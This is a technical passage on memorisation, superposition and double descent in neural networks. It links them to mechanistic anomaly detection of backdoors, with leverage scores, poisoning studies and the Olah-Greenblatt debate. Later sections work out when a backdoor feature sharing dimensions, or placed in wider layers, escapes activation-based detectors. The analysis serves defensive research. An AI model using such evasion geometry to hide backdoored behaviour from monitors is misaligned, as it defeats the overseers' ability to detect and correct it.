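Between these extremes, the network did neither cleanly, and its error on new inputs rose before it fell again, a pattern called double descent. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,000 features, each active 1 per cent of the time. The table gives some results. The loss is the squared difference between an input and its reconstruction, summed over all features. A network that always outputs zeros has a loss of about 1.

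| Training examples | Loss on training examples | Loss on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.000 | 1.103 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.999 |
| 50 | 0.801 | 1.009 |
| 200 | 0.932 | 1.248 |
| 500 | 0.961 | 1.534 |
| 1,000 | 0.975 | 1.058 |
| 5,282 | 0.988 | 0.993 |
| 40,000 | 0.992 | 0.993 |

The network in the last row has a loss of 0.9932. Sun and colleagues found that answering every input with the average training example does slightly better, with a loss of 0.9924. They trained for only 3,000 updates, so longer training might have helped, but two dimensions can never hold much of a 1,000-feature input. In this setting, a network can switch to storing features and still do the task poorly.

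### How much room an example gets

To track the change, Henighan and colleagues measured how much of the hidden space each training example has to itself. They called this its dimensionality:

D(Xᵢ) = ‖hᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ĥᵢ · hⱼ)²

Here hᵢ is the compressed version of example i, ĥᵢ is that vector scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all the training examples, including i itself. If hᵢ is perpendicular to every other example, only its own term is nonzero, and the dimensionality is 1. Any overlap with another example adds to the sum and lowers the dimensionality. When T examples sit at the corners of a regular polygon, the sum is T/2 times the squared length of hᵢ. Each example then has a dimensionality of 2/T, which is 0.4 for five examples and 0.02 for a hundred. Replacing the compressed examples with the columns of W in the same formula gives the dimensionality of a feature.

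On small data sets, the examples' values followed 2/T closely, while the features' values were low. On large data sets, five features had higher values and everything else was low. Those five were noticeably below the 0.4 of a perfect pentagon, probably because the thousands of other features each add a little to the sum. On medium-sized data sets, neither examples nor features had high values.

Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, asked what determines when a network switches to features. Strengthening weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, did not change when the switch happened. It should have made the switch happen earlier if the cause were crowding in the polygon of examples, because crowded polygons need long vectors. When Jermyn varied how rare the features were, the networks switched once each feature had occurred about 10 times in the data. A network has to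 see a feature in several combinations before it can distinguish it from the features that appear with it. The rule was less accurate for networks with more hidden dimensions, and Jermyn suspected that it was incomplete.

### One example repeated five times

The earlier networks stored either examples or features. Jermyn's next experiment, published with the comments on the paper, produced a network that stores both. He trained it on 30,000 examples, enough for each feature to occur about 30 times, but one example appeared five times.

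The trained network again had five prominent directions. Four represented ordinary features, and the fifth represented the repeated example, which had taken the place of a feature. When Jermyn repeated several different examples, each displaced another feature. With more than five repeated examples, the network stored five of them and none of the features.

He also estimated when memorising an example should reduce the loss more than storing a feature. Suppose that storing a feature perfectly reduces the loss by A each time the feature occurs. If the feature occurs 30 times, the total reduction is 30A. An example has about 10 active features, so storing the example reduces the loss by about 10A each time it appears, or 10RA if it appears R times. This is more than 30A when R is above 3.

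More generally, with N features, each active with probability p, a feature occurs pT times and an example contains pN features. The p cancels, which leaves the condition R > T/N. The number of copies needed therefore doesn't depend on how rare the features are, but it grows with the size of the data set. The estimate leaves out constant factors, so the true threshold could be some multiple of T/N.

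Jermyn tested this in settings with 10,000 and 1,000 features. He counted an example as memorised if its dimensionality was in the top 0.1 per cent, which is a loose criterion, since 30 out of 30,000 examples meet it. At larger values of T/N, the line R = 0.4 T/N separated the memorised examples from the rest fairly well. If T/N is 50, the estimate gives 50 copies and the line gives 20.

The line doesn't work for the 30,000-example network. It gives a threshold of 1.2, so a single duplicate should be enough, but Jermyn found that networks behaved normally when an example appeared only two or three times. At low values of T/N, networks needed more than T/N copies to memorise an example. His results therefore suggest that the threshold grows in proportion to the size of the data set, at least for large data sets, but they don't give a reliable threshold for small ones. Networks near the threshold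 sometimes memorised the repeated example partway through training and then lost it again.

### A special case beside the normal machinery

This network is a small model of what a mechanistic anomaly detector is supposed to catch. Its four features are normal mechanisms, which it uses on any input that contains them. The fifth direction is a special case for one exact input, the repeated example. A backdoor has the same structure, with a trigger in place of the repeated example.

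The two-dimensional activation does not distinguish the fifth direction from the others. An activation far out along it is no more extreme than one produced by a strong ordinary feature, so distance from the average is a poor way to detect the memorised example. The weights contain a clue, because the columns of W for the example's 10 or so active features have to add up to a vector in the fifth direction, whereas an ordinary feature needs only one column. But using this clue requires a list of the features, which nobody has for a real network.

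The fifth direction also picks up false signals. About 1 per cent of ordinary inputs share at least one active feature with the memorised example, and these tend to be shifted slightly towards its corner. Two ordinary features on either side of that corner can also resemble it when both are active, just as features 1 and 3 of the pentagon together resemble feature 2. This is very rare here, since any two given features occur together in only one input in a million. It would be more common in a language model, where many features are active at once. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, later used this network to argue that detection requires solving superposition.

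### Replications and sensitivity to settings

Henighan and colleagues designed the task to show the effect in its most extreme form, using nearly perpendicular examples of equal length. They also had to tune the training carefully. Some of their two-dimensional networks left the examples on two circles of different sizes instead of arranging them in a single polygon. Networks with more than three hidden dimensions trained more reliably and still showed double descent, so the effect isn't limited to two dimensions. But in networks with four hidden dimensions, very strong weight decay removed the rise in test loss, and longer training made it larger.

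Jermyn's replication found the same progression from examples to features, but at different data set sizes. His networks left the polygon stage at about 100 examples, compared with about 700 in the original, and began storing features at 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. In between, their test loss reached 5,000, while the original networks' loss never went much above 1. Neither he nor the original team could explain the differences. The team wasn't worried, because it cared whether the transition exists, not where it occurs. Jermyn's network with the repeated example is safely past the transition by either set of results.

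Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student at the University of Tübingen, used a tenth as many features and made each one ten times as common. He found similar polygons and double descent. The transition occurred with data sets a tenth of the size, as Jermyn's rule of 10 occurrences predicts. Double descent also appeared when he changed the loss function or added a ReLU between the layers. In the simplest networks, he could see the stored examples directly in the weights, but small increases in complexity made this much harder.

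With these replications, the shift from examples to features is fairly well established. The evidence for the displaced feature and the threshold comes from Jermyn's own runs, and he thought some of the noise in those runs came from the difficulty of training in two dimensions.

### Memorised text in larger models

Language models go through a similar transition. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of them on data sets of different sizes and estimated that they can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. The models memorised until that capacity was full, at which point double descent began and they started to replace details of individual texts with general patterns. The cause may differ from that in the toy networks, where the switch depended on how often features had occurred. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion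 parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, and developers have trained a model of that size on about 7 terabytes of text. It can memorise only a tiny part of its data, so it is more like Jermyn's network, with its one special case, than like the networks that arranged examples in polygons.

The number of copies also affects memorisation in large models. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions up to 256 times into training sets of 100 billion or 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For the same number of copies, models trained on the larger set memorised less, which agrees with Jermyn's finding that the threshold grows with the amount of data. Larger models needed fewer copies to memorise a text. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter of training, the models had forgotten them by the end.

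Training on other text may cause the forgetting. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They found that other text keeps overwriting the passages that a model memorises from many copies, so the model needs the repetition to restore them. But the models also memorised some passages that occurred five times or fewer, and other training data hardly disturbed these. Jermyn's estimate treats all examples alike, so it can't account for such cases.

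Backdoors may follow a different rule. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used about 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

Indirect evidence also suggests that memorising takes up room a model could put to better use. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) kept repeated documents at a tenth of the training text and varied only the number of repeats. Moderately large collections of documents, repeated many times, did the most harm. At the largest scale, the worst setting wasted about a third of the computing power. This would make sense if a tiny collection takes up little room and a large one, repeated only a few times, isn't worth memorising. But the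 study measured the models' loss and not their internals, so it can't show that memorised text displaced general features.

The toy network is least reliable as a guide to how a memorised example is stored. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5 per cent of which had wrong answers. The models first learned to add, giving correct answers even to the mislabelled problems, and memorised the wrong answers later. Even then, an intermediate layer still gave the correct first digit about half the time, and the final layer replaced it with the memorised one. For one false equation, 3536 + 4028 = 6108, the most influential neuron kept its usual pattern on other inputs, but its activation on this one fell from 2.07 to 0.18. The model stored this special case as a small change in how an ordinary neuron responded to one input,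 rather than as a separate direction.

Different memorised passages can also depend on the same component. In models with up to a billion parameters, Eichin and colleagues stopped the recitation of their sample passages by disabling a single attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. Monitoring a shared component like this might be easier for a detector than looking for a separate direction for every passage.

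Developers can try to isolate memorised text from the start of training. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) trained models on short stories and set aside certain neurons for the repeated ones. Removing these neurons made the models much worse at predicting the repeated stories, but they still performed comparably to ordinary models on new stories. The separation was incomplete, since the loss on the repeated stories rose to only about two-thirds of its level in a model that had never memorised them.

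Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, partly separated memorisation from shared computation in an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters, without listing its features. They looked at how sharply the loss curves when the weights change in different directions. Directions that many inputs use have high curvature on average, while a direction that matters for only one memorised passage is almost flat. Removing the flat directions from parts of three layers reduced exact recitation of memorised passages from 99.9 to 3.4 per cent. They needed examples of memorised text only to choose the layers.

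The edited model kept at least 95 per cent of its original scores on tests of logical reasoning, but only 66 to 74 per cent on arithmetic and 74 to 86 per cent on recalling facts. In one word problem, it set out every step correctly but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. A detector that raised an alarm when a model relied on the flat directions would probably also flag much ordinary arithmetic.

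## Finding memorised digits: a detector that worked

Jermyn knew which example his toy network had memorised because he had repeated it on purpose. In a comment published with the paper by Henighan and colleagues, Chris Olah looked for special cases that nobody had planted, using a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. Superposition is usually hard to study in such a network because nobody knows its features. But if a network stores whole examples as features, researchers know what to look for because they have the training set.

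### One example's share of a direction

In the toy networks, Henighan and colleagues measured how much room an example had along its own activation. Olah expected this to work less well in a real network, where even a memorised example probably activates some ordinary features that it shares with many others. He therefore let the measurement use whichever direction sets the example apart most, and called the result maximal data dimensionality:

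D\*ᵢ = maximum over v of (v · hᵢ)² / Σⱼ (v · hⱼ)²

Here hᵢ is the hidden activation of example i, and v can be any direction. The denominator is the total squared activity of all examples along v, so the fraction is example i's share of that total. A score of 1 means there is a direction along which only example i is active.

Suppose 99 ordinary examples have the activation (1, 0). A memorised example has the activation (1, 1), because it activates the same ordinary feature and a special case of its own. In the direction of its own activation, the memorised example accounts for only 4 per cent of the squared activity. In the direction (0, 1), it accounts for all of the squared activity, so its D\* is 1. The other examples score about 0.01 each.

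### The closed form

The definition seems to require a search over directions, but there is a formula for the answer. Let H be the matrix whose columns are the activation vectors, and let M = HHᵀ. The denominator is then vᵀMv. If M is invertible, we can write v · hᵢ as the dot product of M^(1/2)v and M^(−1/2)hᵢ. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the square of a dot product is at most the product of the two squared lengths, so

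(v · hᵢ)² ≤ (vᵀMv)(hᵢᵀM⁻¹hᵢ)

Dividing by vᵀMv shows that no direction can give example i a share above hᵢᵀM⁻¹hᵢ. The direction v = M⁻¹hᵢ gives exactly that share, and therefore

D\*ᵢ = hᵢᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹hᵢ

If some neurons are never active, M has no inverse, but we can leave those neurons out.

Statisticians call this quantity leverage, and *Computing Lewis Weights to High Precision by Fixed-Point Iteration* (Padmanabhan, 2026) gives the same argument for it. In linear regression, a point's leverage is the amount by which its fitted value changes when its own measured value changes by 1. If we used regression to predict a number for each image from its 512 activations, we could assign almost any number to an image with a leverage near 1 without much effect on the predictions for other images. That is roughly what it takes to memorise an image. The formula contains only activations, not labels or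 outputs, so a high score shows that the network could easily treat an image as a special case, but not that it does.

Leverage is also closely related to the Mahalanobis distance, as *PCA leverage* (2015) notes. When the data are centred, meaning that their average has been subtracted, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the leverage multiplied by one less than the number of examples. D\* does not centre the data, so the two measures can rank examples differently. But Olah's score, which came out of work on superposition, is very similar to the simple detector that treats an activation as a plain list of numbers.

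The formula also shows that every D\* stays the same if we stretch, rotate or skew all the activations with the same invertible matrix, so the score doesn't depend on whether features line up with neurons or have perpendicular directions. As long as no feature's direction is a combination of the others, some v responds to that feature and cancels the rest. With superposition, some features have no such v.

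### The odd-looking digits

Olah found that most training images had similar scores, with a few outliers at both ends. The highest scores were almost 100 times the typical one and tended to belong to odd-looking digits. He was tempted to conclude that the network had memorised these images, but called the evidence far from conclusive.

Those scores are close to the maximum. Summing the formula over all the examples gives the trace of M⁻¹M, which is the number of dimensions. The scores of 60,000 images therefore sum to at most 512 and average at most 0.0085. If a typical image scores about that much, a score 100 times higher is 0.85, which means that a single image accounts for 85 per cent of all squared activity along some direction in the hidden layer.

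Olah suggested that the test could be seen as mechanistic anomaly detection, since it may pick out images that the network classifies for an unusual reason. The test did not require anyone to know what the neurons meant. He added the qualification "albeit within the training set" in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Paper: Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*. ARC's detector learns from trusted data and judges new inputs, whereas this test compared training images with one another. Olah thought that alarming mechanisms probably have to form somewhere on the training set. That is plausible for a backdoor planted through poisoned data, but less helpful for the model that waits for day 50, because its daily check may never produce an unusual activation during training.

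He also warned against expecting every special case to be this easy to find. He took the result as a hint that mechanistic anomaly detection could be even harder than it seems, because superposition could hide the special cases.

### Hobbhahn's replication

In *More findings on maximal data dimension*, Hobbhahn repeated the test with 50,000 MNIST images and found nearly the same curve of scores. He searched for each image's best direction by numerical optimisation instead of using the closed form. Processing the images one at a time took about five hours. Computing HHᵀ once and processing the images in parallel reduced this to about a minute.

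An unfinished search was a bigger problem than a slow one, because it still produces a plausible curve and can lead to false conclusions. Olah suggested checking that the scores sum to the number of neurons that are ever active. The closed form avoids the problem because it only requires inverting one 512-by-512 matrix. It might also have resolved a discrepancy that Hobbhahn suspected was a bug, in which the lowest scores were around 0.01 for one set of random starting weights and 0.0001 for another.

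Scaling every image to the same length, as Olah did, also matters. When Hobbhahn left out this step, digits drawn with thick strokes looked like exceptions only because they have more bright pixels.

Some of his results fit the idea that the score measures how much an image has in common with others. Ones scored lower than zeros on average, as expected, since their shape is more regular. Networks with different starting weights also ranked the images similarly, with rank correlations above 0.87.

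Other results are harder to explain if the score measures memorisation. Weight decay should discourage memorising, but it hardly changed the curve. Hobbhahn expected low scores for the training images that the network misclassified, because it had failed to learn them, but they were scattered evenly across the ranking. Most surprisingly, a network with random weights, which could not have memorised anything, gave almost the same curve as a trained one and ranked the images similarly. A reader commenting on *More findings on maximal data dimension* pointed out that we can't learn anything about the trained network from a pattern that was already present before training.

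The most likely explanation is that an odd image produces an odd activation even in a random layer. The score would then mostly measure how unusual an image is, which is ordinary anomaly detection. Comparing each image's score before and after training would show what training contributes. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader suggested another useful test, which is to score images that the network had not trained on. If memorisation causes the highest scores, new odd-looking digits should not get them. Hobbhahn's post does not include this test.

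Hobbhahn also applied the score to toy networks trained on data sets of different sizes. He expected high, flat curves from networks that had stored examples, and lower, downward-sloping curves from networks that had stored features. The curves seemed to match, which he considered mild evidence that the score works. However, only the change in shape is informative. The scores must sum to the number of dimensions, so the average height of the curve falls as the data set grows, whatever the network has learned.

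### Checking scores against retraining

A more direct way to measure memorisation is to retrain the network without an example. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) defined an example's memorisation value as the amount by which including it in the training data raises the probability that the network classifies it correctly. They estimated this by training thousands of networks on random subsets of the data. MNIST showed little memorisation, which is consistent with Olah's small number of outliers. On CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small photographs in 100 classes, 18,099 images had a memorisation value above 0.25.

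Neither Olah nor Hobbhahn compared D\* with such values, but Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026) did so for another geometric score in *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*. Their score compares how well other images of the same class represent an image in the network's output space with how well the whole data set does. On CIFAR-100, it had a rank correlation of −0.76 with Feldman and Zhang's values, so images that their own class represented poorly tended to be memorised. It flagged only 88 of the 500 most memorised images, while simpler measures, such as the network's loss on each image, flagged 18 or 19. A score can therefore correlate well with memorisation across a whole data set and still miss most of the extreme cases, which a detector is meant to find.

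### How many special cases can stand out

Because the scores in Olah's network sum to at most 512, at most about 600 images could score 0.85, and the other 59,400 would then have to score close to zero. If a network of this size memorised 10,000 images, their average score could be at most 0.051, six times the overall average, and only if every other image scored zero. In practice the memorised images would have to share directions with one another and with ordinary images, and most of them would not have unusually high scores.

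Networks can memorise far more examples than they have dimensions. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained image classifiers with a hidden layer of 1,024 neurons on 50,000 photographs whose labels they had replaced at random. The networks learned the labels anyway, which they could do only by memorising them. The average score in that layer can be at most about 0.02, although every image is a special case. The networks also needed to see each image fewer times when the data set was larger, so they did not learn the images independently of one another.

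The pentagon arrangement shows how sharing directions hides a special case. Suppose a network has four ordinary features, each active in 30 examples, and has memorised one more example. Each example activates only its own direction, with length 1. The table compares the scores when the five directions are perpendicular and when they point to the corners of a pentagon.

| Arrangement | Memorised example | Ordinary examples |
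|---|---|---|
| Five perpendicular directions | 1.00 | 0.033 |
| Pentagon in two dimensions | 0.022 | 0.014 to 0.019 |

With perpendicular directions, the memorised example scores 30 times as high as the others. In the pentagon it scores at most about 1.5 times as high, and a little random variation in the activations could hide the difference. Someone who knew what the five directions stood for could still identify the memorised example immediately.

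Memorised examples can also escape detection without superposition. Feldman and Zhang kept the earlier layers of a trained network fixed and retrained only the last one on subsets of CIFAR-100. The number of images with a memorisation value above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. They concluded that most of the memorising happens in earlier layers, which place a memorised image close to others of its class. A detector that examined only the final hidden layer would probably find little unusual about such an image.

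Repetition lowers the score as well. If k examples have identical activations, their scores add up to at most 1, so each can score at most 1/k. In Olah's network, 118 copies of an image would each score below the average, even if they had a direction to themselves. This is awkward because repetition made Jermyn's network memorise an example. Statisticians call a similar problem masking, where outliers distort the estimate of normal variation so much that they no longer look unusual. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017) gives an example using wine data, where the ordinary Mahalanobis distance reveals no clear outliers but a version that resists distortion reveals eight.

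A trusted set removes both the fixed total and the masking if it contains no anomalies. The detector computes HHᵀ from the trusted activations alone and uses it to score new inputs. *Uniform Sampling for Matrix Approximation* (2014) calls this score generalised leverage and sets it to infinity for a vector that points even partly in a direction absent from the reference data. Scores can now exceed 1. For example, an input that scores 0.85 as part of a data set scores about 5.7 when measured against the rest of that set. But superposition can still cause a miss. In the pentagon, features 1 and 3 active together can produce the same activation as feature 2. If feature 2 is common in the trusted data and the combination of 1 and 3 is the anomaly, the anomaly gets a normal score.

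## Does detection require solving superposition? The 2023 exchange

Olah's score easily detects a memorised digit that has a direction to itself, but may miss one that shares directions with ordinary features. In the 2023 LessWrong discussion of the paper by Henighan and colleagues, Olah concluded more generally that if superposition is widespread, mechanistic anomaly detection will require solving it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was planning to build detectors with causal scrubbing, replied that the approaches he found most promising would not require solving superposition.

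### Why a detector might need every feature

The example was Jermyn's network, which stores one memorised example among four ordinary features. Olah treated the memorised example as a proxy for a backdoor, or some other harmful feature, that a large network stores among many harmless ones. His argument has five steps:

1. Under superposition, a harmful special case can share its dimensions with many harmless features.
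2. A detector therefore has to distinguish the special case from an unusual combination of harmless features.
3. Anyone who can tell whether a feature is active can easily learn the network's sparse code, which consists of the feature directions and the few features that are active on each input.
4. A working detector would therefore be equivalent to a solution to superposition, even if its designers never mention features.
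5. Superposition is probably the hardest problem in mechanistic interpretability, so detection is probably not much easier than interpretability as a whole.

He described all of this as "very uncertain". He said that he didn't fully understand Greenblatt's view, and that there might be better ways to frame the problem than in terms of features. His ranking of the problems has since changed. In a July 2024 update from Anthropic, he wrote that a year earlier he would have named superposition as the most important open problem.

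Jermyn's experiment supports the first two steps, at least for a tiny network. The argument needs the third step to get from detection to interpretability, but the discussion mentioned it only in parentheses.

### What Greenblatt thought a detector could leave out

Greenblatt agreed that a working detector must register when an atypical feature is active, but he did not think it had to identify the feature or find its direction.

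He had in mind a version of ARC's worst-case rule, in which the detector searches for an explanation that covers the trusted set but not the new input. A new search for every input would be very slow, so he suggested finding one basic explanation in advance and quickly adjusting it for each input.

The search for an explanation has to handle overlapping features. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, already finds weights that can use features in superposition without being given a list of them. Greenblatt hoped it could also find an explanation of those weights. The explanation would then decode the features implicitly, much as the network does, and people might be unable to extract the feature directions from it. He thought extraction would be especially difficult with causal scrubbing.

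He also said that the argument from gradient descent probably didn't work in exactly this form, that it wasn't clear what properties an explanation needs, and that he had trouble putting his intuitions into words. He left a worked example for a later comment.

Olah had already allowed for implicit solutions. He expected that any successful method would have to do something equivalent to solving superposition, and that one could work backwards from it to the sparse code. The two therefore disagreed about whether the sparse code could be recovered from such a method.

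### The special case in two dimensions

In the pentagon, when the special case's two neighbours are both fully active, they look exactly like the special case at strength 0.62. The two far corners only lower the reading, so no combination of ordinary features with strengths up to 1 can exceed 0.62. If the special case always appears alone and at full strength, as the memorised example does, a threshold of 0.8 separates it from every harmless combination.

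The detector doesn't need to start with the special direction. A plot of enough trusted activations would show that none extends past 0.62 towards the fifth corner, and that a new point at 1 lies outside the region they fill. Olah acknowledged that the two-dimensional geometry makes this case fairly easy, and said the problem has to be solved in general.

The threshold is less reliable if the special case can occur alongside ordinary features. A fully active feature at a far corner subtracts 0.81 from the reading, leaving 0.19, so the detector misses the special case. If each ordinary feature is active on 5 per cent of inputs, always at full strength, at least one far-corner feature is active on about 10 per cent of inputs.

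### The special case in a thousand dimensions

In large networks, unlike in the pentagon, many features are active at once, and nobody can plot the region that ordinary activations fill. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions, and each input activates 100 harmless features drawn from a much larger collection with random directions. One special feature is active on a few inputs. Every active feature, including the special one, has strength 1.

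First suppose we know the special direction. The overlap between two random directions in 1,000 dimensions averages zero and has a variance of 1/1,000. The 100 harmless features therefore produce interference with a variance of 100/1,000 = 0.1, which is a standard deviation of 0.316. The special feature adds 1 to the reading, or 1/0.316 ≈ 3.2 standard deviations. A threshold of 1 catches half of the special inputs and wrongly flags about 800 normal inputs per million. Lowering the threshold to catch 84 per cent of the special inputs raises the false alarms to about 15,000 per million.

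Now suppose we don't know the direction and have to use the Mahalanobis distance. The trusted activations have a variance of 0.1 in every direction, so the squared distance is the activation's squared length (measured from the trusted average) divided by 0.1. For normal inputs, the squared distance averages 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. The special feature adds 1 to the squared length on average, and therefore 10 to the squared distance, which is only about 0.2 standard deviations. To catch half of the special inputs, the detector would have to flag about 41 per cent of the normal ones.

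Even this figure overstates the shift, because it assumes that exactly 100 harmless features are active on every input. One more harmless feature increases the squared length as much as the special feature does. If the number of active harmless features varies between inputs with a standard deviation of 10, the shift falls to about 0.1 standard deviations.

The special feature is much easier to detect if it has a dimension almost to itself. Suppose that trusted activations vary along its direction with a standard deviation of only 0.01. The special feature then adds (1/0.01)² = 10,000 to the squared distance, which is more than 200 times the standard deviation of the squared distance, so it can be detected without knowing its direction in advance. The table compares the four cases, with the threshold set to catch half of the special inputs.

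| Case | Shift in standard deviations | False alarms per million normal inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared dimensions, direction known | 3.2 | 800 | 0.99 |
| Shared dimensions, direction unknown | 0.2 | 410,000 | 0.56 |
| The same, with a varying number of active features | 0.1 | 460,000 | 0.53 |
| Nearly unused dimension, direction unknown | over 200 | practically none | 1.00 |

Many cases will lie between these extremes. To shift the squared distance by three standard deviations, the special feature needs a direction in which trusted activations vary about a quarter as much as they typically do. A stronger feature is also easier to detect, because the shift grows with the square of the feature's strength. In the shared case, a special feature nearly four times as strong as an ordinary one would stand out by about three standard deviations even if we didn't know its direction. A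 backdoor that researchers plant carelessly may be easy to find for either reason.

A better statistic alone can't solve the shared case. If the harmless activations look like random noise with equal spread in every direction, and the special direction could be any direction, then the activation's length contains all the useful information. A better detector has to use something else, such as the fact that the harmless activations are actually sums of a few features. Someone with a list of the harmless features could work out which 100 were active, provided the list isn't too long for the layer, and subtract them. That would leave the special feature, even if it wasn't on the list. This approach relies on solving superposition. Greenblatt's approach would use the network's weights instead.

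### What the weights add

The special feature affects the output only if later parts of the network respond to it, so some of the weights must pick out its direction, at least roughly. The network therefore has the advantage described in the first row of the table, while an observer who looks only at activation lengths is in the situation described in the second or third.

This advantage grows with the width of the layer. In a layer with d dimensions and the same kind of random interference, a feature whose reading is z standard deviations above the noise shifts the squared Mahalanobis distance by z²/√(2d) standard deviations. If z is 10, a threshold at 5 standard deviations gives a wrong reading about 3 times in 10 million, so a backdoor that relied on this feature would work almost perfectly. With a constant number of active features, the squared distance shifts by 2.2 standard deviations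 in 1,000 dimensions but only 0.7 in 10,000, and the AUROC falls from 0.93 to 0.69. The backdoor works equally well in both layers but would be much harder for an outside observer to detect in the wider one.

A causal scrubbing detector would use the information in the weights by running the network. For example, the image classifier answers "airplane" whenever a checkerboard appears, but the explanation of its behavior on trusted pictures might be that only the kind of object matters. Given a picture of a frog with a checkerboard, the detector could swap in the activations from a trusted picture of another frog. The answer would change from "airplane" to "frog", so the explanation would fail and the detector would raise an alarm. Nobody would need to find the checkerboard's direction, because the swap replaces whole activations.

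Choosing what to swap is difficult because it requires confirming that both pictures show frogs without relying on the model's answer, which the backdoor has changed. A second classifier might be enough for a property as simple as the kind of animal. But if the explanation depends on properties that only the model represents, and it represents them in superposition, finding a matching input could require separating the features after all.

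Research on computation in superposition gives some support to Greenblatt's premise that networks can use overlapping features without an explicit list. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it computes more features than it has neurons. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes two constructions from 2024 that do this across many layers. Hänni and colleagues' construction alternates computing layers with layers that correct the accumulated errors. With d dimensions, it can imitate circuits roughly d^(3/2) wide, or about 30,000 features for 1,000 dimensions. Adler and Shavit's construction applies a threshold after every stage and approaches d², or about a million features. Both constructions keep removing interference before it builds up, so the information needed to separate the features they use is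 somewhere in the weights.

People designed those weights by hand, but training can also find similar solutions. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), a small network had to process 100 features with fewer than 100 neurons. When training penalised the squares of its errors, it learned half of the features perfectly and ignored the rest. When training penalised the fourth powers, which makes large errors much more costly, the network learned all 100 about equally well. A comparison network that handled half of the features exactly and added a constant offset for the others had about 26 times the loss. Whether gradient descent finds weights that share neurons among features therefore depends on the objective. The researchers also had the correct output for every feature, which someone training a detector would not have for a harmful feature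 that nobody foresaw.

Another result makes a detector for "anything atypical" look harder to build. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) distinguishes the average error of the individual computations in a layer from the chance that the whole layer handles an input correctly. The average doesn't depend on the number of computations, so a layer can have an expected error fraction below 10⁻²¹ and still fail on most inputs if it performs enough computations. An alarm that goes off when any of many readings looks unusual has the same problem. If each direction gives 800 false alarms per million normal inputs, a detector that watches 10,000 directions would average about 8 false alarms per normal input.

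A higher threshold prevents this only if the layer is wide enough. The largest of m noisy readings is typically about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above zero. With k active features in d dimensions, one standard deviation is √(k/d), so a feature of strength 1 exceeds the largest false reading only when d is greater than about 2k ln m. For 100 active features out of 100,000, that is about 2,300 dimensions. *The Ball and the Box* gives the same scaling, k log m, for reading features by thresholds when their directions are random. The layer in the example has only 1,000 dimensions, so simple thresholds would fail even if every feature's direction were known. They would work easily with 10 active features.

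These calculations don't show which mechanism a trained network uses. *The Ball and the Box* warns that learned solutions may not work like the theoretical constructions, and that a network with far fewer dimensions than features could be using any of several mechanisms.

Reading features out of the weights has its own interference problem. If two features have overlapping directions, a weight that responds to one will also respond slightly to the other, which creates a connection that may serve no purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. They consider them a central obstacle to understanding a network's circuits in general, and turned to explaining its behaviour on single examples mainly to avoid them. A detector also has the advantage of judging one input at a time, but it has to compare that input with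 everything in the trusted set, so it can't avoid general claims about the network entirely.

### From a detector to a dictionary

The third step of Olah's argument is sound if the detector gives a separate answer for each feature. Suppose a detector correctly labels 10,000 inputs on which one feature is active, in the same 1,000-dimensional layer. If we average their activations and subtract the average for inputs without the feature, we get the feature's direction plus some remaining interference. The interference on one input has length about √100 = 10, and averaging over 10,000 inputs reduces it to 10/√10,000 = 0.1. The cosine between the estimated and true directions is then about 0.995, where 1 would be a perfect match. Repeating this for every feature gives the whole dictionary, as long as the features occur independently.

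However, Greenblatt's detector produces a single output for all atypical features together. If only one atypical feature exists, the same average recovers its direction but not those of the thousands of harmless features. If fifty atypical features trigger the detector equally often, the average mixes their fifty directions. Further analysis might separate them, but the detector's output doesn't identify which feature triggered it. In this form, the argument that a detector would yield a dictionary of features fails.

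It can be partly repaired if the detector works for any trusted set. If the trusted set contains no French texts, the alarm becomes a detector for French. Someone has to recognise French texts to leave them out, though, and nobody could do the same for a feature that has no name. But small random trusted sets would each lack different rare features by chance. Whether an input set off the alarm would depend on which of its features each set lacked, and the pattern of alarms across many sets might reveal which features inputs share. Laboratories similarly find infected samples by testing overlapping pools.

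A fully general and reliable detector might therefore contain enough information, in principle, to recover a dictionary. Recovering it would require a great many runs of the detector, which would have to stay accurate even with small trusted sets. A practical detector has to work for only one trusted set, so its success wouldn't imply that anyone could list the network's features.

It is also uncertain whether a feature dictionary would be enough for detection. Olah treated an unusual combination of ordinary features as something the detector should ignore. In ARC's examples, however, such a combination may be the anomaly, as when a deceptive model uses its ordinary knowledge of the world for a new purpose.

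The distinction can also depend on the layer. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* describes a network as a sequence of features, each of which is a function of some features in the layer before. A backdoor might compute "A and B" from two ordinary features that almost never occur together. The trigger is then an unusual combination of harmless features in the first layer and a special feature in the next. A person with a perfect list of the first layer's features would find only familiar ones and would have to notice that their combination was strange.

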